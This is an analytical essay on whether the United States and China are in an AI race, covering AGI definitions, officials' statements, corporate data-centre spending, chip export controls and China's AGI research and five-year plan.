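# The US–China AI race: whether it is real, and how believing in it can make AI development more dangerous

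## What would count as an AI race between the United States and China?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and executives say the two countries are in a race. They mean different things by this. Some mean that both countries are trying to build machines that outthink people. Others worry that Chinese factories will adopt AI faster than American ones, and still others are thinking of armies or computer chips. Some of these races could be real and others imaginary, so it helps to consider each one separately.

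### What the prize would be

The most ambitious version of the claim concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary a little. RAND Europe (2025), a policy research institute, looks only at economically useful cognitive work and asks that AI match or exceed humans at most of it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an official who talks about winning at it may have nothing so exotic in mind.)

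Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and on power would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not the system can do everything a person can. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) illustrates that scale in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

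Some people go further and think whoever gets there first could stay ahead for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on how many clever people a country can hire, so the side with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest, and a small lead would widen. The leader would use the same systems for cyberattack, missile defence, new weapons and factory production, until it could easily disarm its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for that position in a 2014 book, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, thinks a lead of only months could be enough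 if AI improved itself quickly.

If all this is right, wanting one's own country to win is not foolish. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that the CEOs of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both believe a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do.

But a lot has to go right for the winner. The leader has to keep control of its own superintelligence, and Amadori and colleagues describe a rival camp of experts who expect humanity to lose that control, in which case it matters little which country built it. The lead also has to last. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spies to wipe out any lead, and that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. New ideas also take time to pass through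 procurement and production before they change anything. Nobody has yet held the kind of lead the doctrine describes, so the argument rests on reasoning about machines that do not exist. The argument is still worth taking seriously, but the prize is uncertain, which matters when judging who is racing for it.

### Four contests under one name

People use the term "AI race" for four different contests: building AGI or superintelligence first, spreading existing AI through the economy (which economists call diffusion), using AI in the armed forces, and securing chips and computing power. A country can compete hard in one of these while barely competing in another.

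The United States could be pursuing AGI intensely without being in a military spending race. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race story. Yet AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, according to Scharre in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

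China's AI+ Initiative, a national plan to bring AI into one industry after another, is an example of diffusion. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A government could pursue such a plan energetically and have no interest in who builds the first superhuman machine. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want AGI, so the example applies only to the government's plan.

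*Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, a 2019 article, describes a Russian target of making 30% of the country's military force robotic by 2025. The target shows only that the government wanted AI for its army, and Rendall and colleagues put just China and the United States at the forefront of AI development. They also note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which makes the island central to the contest over computing power but not a contender for AGI.

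These distinctions matter because officials who agree that America must win the AI race can favor opposite policies, depending on which contest they mean. A US government that fears a Chinese AGI has good reason to impose export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If the contest is over whose technology the world uses, selling chips to Chinese firms can look like winning. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made roughly that argument. According to Transformer, he preferred Chinese AI that ran on American chips to a China that made its own chips.

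### A test in four parts

Plain rivalry is common and often healthy. A race is a narrower thing, and four conditions pick it out:

1. Both sides want the same goal.
2. Being first matters to them.
3. Each reacts to the other.
4. They speed up at a cost to safety.

Two countries can both work hard on AI without racing, because a race requires them to pursue the same goal. If one wants superintelligence and the other wants more productive factories, they aren't competing to reach the same thing first, though each may alarm the other.

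Whether being first matters is partly a question about beliefs. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the race metaphor implies a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. AGI might have a finish line, if the dominance doctrine is correct, but diffusion has no obvious one. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for the one who does it, and that people who call themselves racers and behave like racers can be wrong about their own interests. Two governments that believed in the prize would still meet the condition that being first matters, even if the prize turned out to be worthless or deadly.

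It is hard to establish that what one country does changes what the other does. An American laboratory may hurry because of China or because another American laboratory is about to release a better product, and the two motives look much alike from outside. The useful evidence is therefore a decision that would have gone differently without the rival country.

People cut corners on safety even when they have no foreign rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Such haste is dangerous whatever its cause, but it counts as evidence of a race between countries only if somebody can trace it to the other country.

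### Competition, arms race, sprint

States try to improve their armies and economies all the time, so Scharre uses a definition from the scholar Michael Wallace to distinguish an arms race from this normal activity. In 1979, Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. The normal growth rate was 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

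Scharre concludes that military AI does not qualify as a race. His main figure is a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He says that adding private investment would make the total much larger, but that most of that money does not go into weapons.

The conclusion looks sound for 2020, but the figure is not quite the right evidence for it, because Wallace's test concerns growth and a small budget can grow quickly. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. (The gap between $800 million and $5 billion shows how much the total depends on what one counts as AI.) That growth would easily meet Wallace's threshold if it applied to AI alone, but he set it for whole military budgets.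 AI spending is only about 1% of the total, too little to make the whole budget grow that fast.

Some writers also object to the word "arms". Heather Roff wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre, who quotes her with approval, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that people who declare an arms race usually want something, such as more spending or a way to attack the incumbents. The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, objects on economic grounds that the metaphor presents AI as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, when much of the benefit would come from growth.

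Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which describes a situation where one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe and provoke a response. He considers this dangerous because armies could automate more and more of their decisions merely to keep pace with each other, and could field systems before testing them properly.

The comparison with electricity works well for diffusion and most military uses, but less well for superintelligence. No country ever used electricity to disarm every other country in a few months, which is roughly what the dominance doctrine predicts for superintelligence. Whether people find the comparison irrelevant or the talk of an arms race exaggerated depends on whether they accept that doctrine, so much of the disagreement over the term is about what the winner would gain. Scharre was also writing in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT made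 AGI an active concern in Washington.

A sprint is different from a race. Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, uses "sprint" to mean a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. His benchmark is spending of 0.4% of GDP in the peak year, which was about $84 billion for the United States when he wrote.

The benchmark is hard to apply to private spending. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, far more than $84 billion, so they have passed it on money alone. But they are competing with each other as well as with China, and much of what they build will serve paying customers, whereas the Manhattan Project had one client and one purpose. The benchmark is therefore useful for judging scale, but it is a poor guide to whether a country has organised itself around a single goal.

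Belfield worries that well-meaning experts will come to believe that an opponent has a real chance, say more than 10%, of reaching AGI first, and will push their own government into a sprint when the opponent isn't sprinting. This mistaken race fails the test above because only one side is racing, but it still makes AI development less safe, because the sprinting side has less time to solve the safety problems. Belfield's first piece of advice is to make sure that you are actually in a race.

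### How the phrase spread

Early talk of an AI arms race was often a warning against one. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons, in which they asked whether humanity would start a global AI arms race or prevent it. *Mainframes*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language that framed AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. The study covered only three outlets and also counted rivalry between companies, so its results can't establish when Americans began to fear China's progress in AI. They do show that competitive language was already common before Beijing gave Americans a particular reason to use it.

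In 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing the race began that year. Foreign Policy (2019) reported that by the end of 2019, the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang had warned in a presidential debate that America might be losing the AI arms race to China.

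In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US body chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Its report never used the words "AI arms race", according to Salon (2021), but newspapers described a contest, with a *Washington Post* headline that China "could trounce" America in AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials in the Biden administration began to say that China must not reach AGI first, and the idea of an AI race took on its most ambitious meaning.

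*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the risks of the race narrative and the risks of an actual race as separate dangers. The harms it discusses include weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Either danger can exist without the other. Two governments could race in secret, or a country could rush because it wrongly believes a rival is racing against it.

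A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs made a stronger claim, that the real danger for each country is the rush to deploy unsafe systems once everyone believes in a race, rather than falling behind. People who accept the dominance doctrine will not agree to dismiss the danger of falling behind. If the winner could keep its lead permanently, a government would have to weigh that danger against the danger of haste.

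## Is the United States racing China?

American officials say they are racing China, but the government has done things that make little sense if it is trying to reach AGI first. Four private American companies plan to invest several times what a Manhattan Project would cost at today's scale, which also makes the race look real, but they would have good reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

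### What officials have said

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct official call for a race. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A government that took this advice would meet the first two conditions for a race on its own side, because it would be aiming for AGI and would want to get there first. But the Commission has no power to start such a programme, so its advice is evidence of what some well-placed people in Washington wanted and little evidence of what the government did.

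Senior officials under President Biden seem to have held a similar view in private. In January 2025 the Axios reporters Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen described their background conversations with what they called Biden's "high command". According to the passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, the officials worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt" that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. This is some evidence of their views, since people tend to be franker in private than in speeches. But it is two reporters' summary of talks with unnamed officials, and officials often brief reporters because they want a message to reach the public.

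Biden's policies fit the story of a race, though. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a strategy of helping American companies pursue AGI and slowing China down, starting with the export controls of October 2022. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the desire for an AGI lead reportedly helped motivate a later rule limiting access to American technology worldwide. These measures are good evidence for the third condition, that each side reacts to the other, because the United States wouldn't restrict chip sales to China without some worry about China.

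President Trump's administration uses the word "race" more freely, but often means something else by it. In July 2025 it published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". In the plan's first line, Transformer reports, the administration declared that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. An opening quotation from Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Yet the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts only three substantive references to China in the plan. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the government on what the plan should contain.

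Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the government for now treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. That description fits the plan's language better than its contents. The plan would remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage state AI laws, get the government to buy AI faster and spread American technology as widely as possible. These steps could help a company build AGI, but they would make just as much sense to someone who thought AGI was decades away and wanted American firms to sell more software.

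Some of Trump's advisers have held roughly that view. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Even OpenAI, which does want to build AGI, sometimes describes the prize this way. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in March 2025 that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports. A country that loses a race to spread its technology loses business and influence, but it is not disarmed.

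Trump's own statements are harder to interpret. In July 2025 he declared that America had started the AI race and would win it, according to Babic and Wong (2026). Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026, around the time he played down calls to slow AI development, he announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was leading China and would continue to. If he meant this literally, he believes that being first matters a great deal. But he didn't say what winning would mean, and a slogan is weak evidence of a government's aims.

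Trump sounded different on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, chaired by China's president, Xi Jinping. He called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", by which he seems to have meant AI in general. He said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people would have to manage carefully, and he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle it. In the remarks that The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes, he did not mention a race and gave prosperity and growth as his reasons, which would apply even without competition from China.

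### How the money compares with a sprint

Belfield's benchmark for a sprint is 0.4% of GDP in the peak year. That came to $84 billion when he wrote, which implies a GDP of $21 trillion. US GDP is now roughly $31 trillion, so the benchmark has risen to about $124 billion.

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures that the *Financial Times* compiled and *Tom's Hardware* reported. The table compares that sum and the Pentagon's AI budget request with the benchmark.

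| | Amount | Share of US GDP | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint benchmark | $124 billion | 0.4% | 1 |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% | 5.8 |
| Pentagon's AI budget request, 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.006% | 0.015 |

The companies' total capital spending overstates the effort to build AGI, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Much of the AI capacity will be used to answer people's questions and write their code, and the companies expect it to pay for itself. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that the companies also hope the new data centres will lead to AGI. The same data centre can serve customers and later train a more capable model, so the spending can't be divided cleanly between the two.

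Spending on AGI would reach the benchmark even if it were only 17% of the $725 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but a far lower one would be surprising.

The government itself spends far less. The Pentagon's request is about a seventieth of the benchmark, and most military AI has little to do with AGI. The Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to speed up scientific research with the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers. His executive order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but an executive order cannot provide new money by itself. Trump has also endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that is large enough to deserve the comparison. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that its backers justify it by the need to keep up in the AI race. Those backers are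 technology companies, and the state is not paying for it.

Investors are paying for the data centres, and they want a return. If customers stopped paying for AI, much of this investment would end regardless of what China was doing. Spending in the United States is therefore on the scale of a sprint, but the government is not directing one.

### Whom the companies are racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race to AGI is real, but he doubts that China is trying to win it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He writes, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the current race is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. He and Loke make the same argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

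If China's AI industry disappeared overnight, the American companies would probably not slow down by much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers, investors and researchers. Executives who expect AGI within a few years would still expect the first company to build it to become enormously rich. Shareholders who had paid for data centres would still want them used.

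In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One of the officials came to think that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI went on to raise that kind of money privately, including $13 billion from Microsoft, so its work did not depend on officials believing the claim.

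But the thought experiment doesn't rule out that the companies are racing China as well as each other. If Google had disappeared instead, OpenAI would still have had to worry about Anthropic, Meta and others, and it probably wouldn't have slowed down much either. It would be strange to conclude from this that OpenAI isn't racing Google. When a company has several rivals, each can be a real rival even though removing any one of them would change little.

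News from China sometimes changes what American companies do. Chinese companies have released very good open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and The Wire China reports that this has already changed decisions about open release at American companies, including OpenAI. This looks more like competition for users than a race to AGI, however, because a company that thought it was about to gain a permanent advantage over China would have little reason to release models that people in China could download.

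Some executives also appear to fear China sincerely. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but people can profit from a belief and still hold it. Someone who thought that an authoritarian state might dominate the world with AGI would say more or less what Amodei says, and would feel some pressure to keep his own company near the front.

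China probably has a larger effect through the government. Congress or the White House could make companies slow down when they wouldn't choose to, but competition with China is one of the main objections to doing so. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration cites the risk of losing ground as a reason not to regulate. Without China, the companies might want to go just as fast, but they would find it harder to argue against being made to slow down. Resisting regulation because of China is also the closest the American government comes to meeting the fourth condition, speeding up in a way that reduces safety.

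Officials can cite competition with China to justify a decision that it may not have caused. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong new model, on the same day. Sacks then said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 is very unlikely to have caused the decision, since it came out the same day. A more general worry about China may have contributed, but so may a dislike of regulation or of Biden.

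### Where the government's conduct does not fit

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a stricter test of conduct in *Against racing to AGI*. They define a country as racing to AGI if its main aim in advanced AI is to speed up and get there first. Unless it has strong reasons to do otherwise, such a country would avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asked for almost exactly this in August 2026, when he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

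Neither administration has followed both rules consistently. Biden restricted China's access to chips but issued the executive order that, in Sacks's view, held back American companies. Trump scrapped the order and then loosened the restrictions. His administration has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

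They mention other conduct that is hard to reconcile with a crash programme. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, targeted all federal employees still in their probationary period for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff. A government preparing its own Manhattan Project would presumably have kept them. Washington also has not imposed anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. American companies publish some of their research and sell access to their models worldwide.

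Defenders of the chip sales can reply that the H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, that the sales earn money American firms can spend on research, and that they serve Sacks's aim of keeping Chinese AI on American chips. These arguments are reasonable if the contest is about market share. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's priority in those terms, as exporting American chips, data storage and AI models around the world.

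The reply is much weaker if the contest is for AGI. Computing power is one of the main things a developer needs to train a more capable model. A government that believed a lead of a few months could permanently decide the balance of power would be very unlikely to approve the sales, because no amount of revenue would be worth helping a rival close that lead. More likely, the Trump administration wants American companies to dominate the market, while some of those companies are racing each other to build AGI.

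## Is China racing to build AGI?

Several of China's leading AI companies want to build AGI, and the head of one, Alibaba, wants to go on to superintelligence. The government funds AGI research too, but its national plans put far more weight on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. On the public evidence, the companies are trying to build AGI and the government would like to have it eventually, but there are few signs of a national race to build it.

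### What the companies want

Alibaba is one of China's main cloud-computing and AI companies. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that AGI had become the company's primary objective. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has also said he hopes to create AGI, as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan.

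*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Zilan Qian, 2026) quotes Zhang Peng, the head of the company Z.ai, on how he would build AGI. He would build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, give it hands and feet, and let it learn from the results of its actions.

Several of these companies probably mean what they say about AGI, though their executives have reasons to exaggerate. Zhang was speaking shortly before Z.ai went public, and Alibaba sells the kind of computing power that building superintelligence would require. But American executives have the same reasons, and few people doubt that OpenAI wants AGI. Qian also finds similar ideas among university researchers and scientists close to the state, not all of whom have something to sell.

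The leading Chinese labs have roughly the same goal as the leading American ones. That doesn't show that they care about getting there before the Americans, or that they would slow down if OpenAI closed. A Chinese lab has to keep up with domestic rivals such as Alibaba and DeepSeek if it wants customers, just as OpenAI has to keep up with Google.

### AGI research with public money

The case that Beijing is racing to build AGI starts with what the state funds. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (CSET, 2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou write that China and the United States are racing to build AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. Most of their evidence comes from Wuhan, a large industrial city in central China.

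In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". They planned to supply AI to the city's factories, businesses and laboratories, where it would learn from the work it did. In November 2022, a second group, led by Peking University, opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", a society of millions of simulated people. The researchers want to use it to predict the long-term effects of policies and help officials manage large cities. Both groups think AI that learns from a real or realistic environment could develop into AGI, while AI that only reads text might not.

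Hannas and colleagues also found national backing for this work. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, included simulations of this kind in its guide for AGI research.

Wuhan is not the only example. The Jamestown Foundation traces AGI programmes in several other places:

- In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
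- In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", with shared computing power and money for research on large models.
- Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped to run a national competition that drew more than 300 teams.
- In April 2025 Shanghai announced its own AGI programme, covering robots, scientific research and brain-inspired systems.

These programmes show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and will pay for research on it. Trying to build it first would take far more money and computing power, and the effort in Wuhan is small. Hannas and colleagues report that the city's AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main model, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI in America, manages about one petaflop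 in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training. If the Wuhan figure refers to the same arithmetic, the centre had the computing power of about 400 H100s. That same month, Elon Musk's company xAI was starting up a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s.

Some of the local programmes also look more like ordinary economic development. Anhui offered its largest subsidies to winning teams that moved their projects to the province. Inner Mongolia, which was trying to attract data centres, launched its own general AI competition together with a centre for bringing AI into industry. Officials seeking investment have good reason to name a competition after a fashionable term like "general AI".

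Labels can also hide work on AGI. Qian describes state-backed labs that want to work on AGI and justify it as part of the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. Whether a programme has "general AI" in its title is therefore not enough to show whether it is part of a race to build AGI.

### A phrase in the five-year plan

In March 2026 China adopted its fifteenth five-year plan, which sets the government's priorities up to 2030. The research firm Trivium China called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

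People disagree about whether this means AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses but not necessarily a highly intelligent one. Costigan prefers that translation in DigiChina's forum. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* pointed out that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan carries more weight because the government usually ties officials' promotions to its priorities.

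Qian thinks the old translation no longer works, because the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately, in the next sentence. She is probably right. China already has general-purpose models, so its government doesn't need to explore pathways towards them.

But even if the phrase means AGI, "exploring pathways" is a weak commitment, and the plan contains much stronger ones. The government wants about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation and 500,000 new base stations for an advanced form of 5G. For computer chips, machine tools, advanced materials and a few other technologies, it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". General AI isn't in that group and has no target or date. In the plan's list of frontier sciences, the entry on AI covers chips, software, model design and security. A "brain-inspired general intelligence system" does appear, but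 at the end of an entry on brain research that is mostly about understanding and treating the brain.

The government's planned feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" could matter more, because a developer would need such clusters to train the most capable models. If the government builds them, China will be better placed to sprint later. But if it had already decided to sprint, it would probably be past the feasibility stage.

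Most of the plan's material on AI concerns topics other than AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, according to DigiChina. Much of this material concerns the AI+ (or "AI Plus") diffusion plan. The state newspaper China Daily reports that the government expects AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.47 trillion) under the five-year plan (Yan 2026, *15th Five-Year Plan*). The five-year plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes. The government's work report, also published in March, sets priorities for the current year, and Costigan found no mention of AGI in it.

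The Jamestown Foundation thinks this distinction between AGI and diffusion is false. It argues that the State Council, China's cabinet, made AGI part of national planning in August 2025 when it issued the detailed AI+ policy, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Beijing doesn't have to choose between AGI and diffusion, because companies that sell AI to factories earn money and collect data that they can use to build better models, which then have more uses in factories.

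Encouraging businesses to use AI does help AI companies earn money, but it isn't good evidence that a government is trying to build AGI, because most governments that do it aren't. China's milestones are also mainly about use. The State Council wants new AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with the models it has today, and building AGI in a laboratory wouldn't be enough to meet them.

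Better evidence for a race comes from Xi Jinping himself. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, the Jamestown Foundation reports. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) had already described Chinese leaders as pursuing a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The April meeting also heard from Zheng Nanning, a professor who takes AGI seriously and, according to Qian, thinks of it as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world. But Xi was talking about everything from chips and software to basic theory, and he could have given the same speech if he wanted China to dominate the AI industry but thought AGI was decades away.

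### A slower road to AGI

Many American researchers expect to reach AGI mostly through software, by having AI systems take over AI research, but many Chinese scientists doubt that language and code are enough to get there.

Zhang Bo, who began studying AI in robots at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, expects progress in three stages. Language models learn by talking with people, AI agents then learn by acting in virtual worlds, and finally robots learn by acting in the physical one. Wang Zhongyuan, who directs a state-affiliated AI institute in Beijing, also considers interaction with people in the real world essential. Qian puts these ideas together as a loop:

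1. A model takes in pictures, sound and other information as well as text.
2. It learns to predict what will happen in the world if it does something.
3. A robot carries out the action.
4. The model compares the result with its prediction and corrects itself.

Researchers call AI systems that have a body, such as robots, embodied AI. These systems learn more slowly than software alone because physical tasks, such as folding a shirt, take time to practice. Chinese scientists who believe in this approach tend to expect AGI later than the heads of American companies do.

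China could still be racing to AGI by a different route from the US. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats robots and other physical systems as China's critical pathway to AGI. China has many factories where robots could practise, and if the scientists are right about how intelligence works, its route may even be the better one.

But the government has reasons other than AGI to want robots. China's workforce is shrinking, labour is getting more expensive, and officials may want robots to help look after the elderly in the coming decades. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, lists economic growth and greater economic and military power among the benefits policymakers see in embodied AI, and adds AGI only as a possible one.

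The belief in a slower path also suits Chinese companies, because export controls leave them short of advanced chips and the theory gives chips less importance and factories more. Qian suspects that the chip shortage and sincere scientific belief have shaped each other, and the two would be hard to separate. The belief isn't universal. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. Z.ai treats programming agents as central, much as American companies do.

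Other influential people in China don't think AGI should be the aim. Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI strategy, says that it matters more to deliver useful AI to everyone. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's interest in practical problems with what he sees as America's more philosophical pursuit of AGI. (Huawei sells the equipment for solving practical problems, so he isn't a neutral observer.)

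### How the government's conduct compares

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They find that it isn't obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to get there before the United States. Qian, who takes Chinese interest in AGI more seriously than most, still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

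China's openness is some of the best evidence for this view. Its companies release many of their best models with open weights, and the government encourages them to. If Beijing believed that a lead of a few months in AGI would decide the balance of power, it would be very strange to let its best labs give their work away. It would be similarly strange for Washington, if it believed this, to allow American chip sales to China. Open release makes more sense if the Chinese government wants the world to use Chinese AI. It also suits companies that are short of computing power. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in DigiChina's forum, argues that such a company can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency.

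Chinese leaders also talk about cooperation, but their speeches are weaker evidence. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for a "symphony of international cooperation", The Daily Jagran reports. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing countries. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, which the state magazine *Beijing Review* published in September 2026, Edemilson Paraná warns that talk of a race can push both countries to go faster.

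China may sincerely hold these views, but a country that was behind would have reason to express them whether or not it was racing. The country with less technology gains the most when everyone shares it, and the leader gives up the most when everyone slows down.

Chinese officials use more combative language when addressing their own bureaucracy than in speeches abroad. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan contains phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and talk of winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". He finds it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. The domestic language deserves more weight because Chinese officials have to act on it. It shows that the government considers itself in a contest with other countries over technology, and American restrictions on chips have clearly made it more determined to produce its own. But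 the battle metaphors and the "unconventional measures" mostly concern technologies that China fears losing access to.

There is little evidence that Beijing accepts more danger in order to reach AGI sooner. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that Chinese regulators often let a new technology grow and step in when specific harms appear. They now treat generative AI this way, which is risky because the technology could do great harm before anyone noticed. But they treated internet companies the same way years ago, when nobody in government was worrying about AGI, so the habit seems to come from wanting growth.

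The companies therefore meet the first of the four conditions for a race, and the government meets it in part. Beijing clearly reacts to Washington and wants to be ahead in AI as a whole. Nobody has shown that it cares much about being first to AGI or that it is giving up safety to get there.

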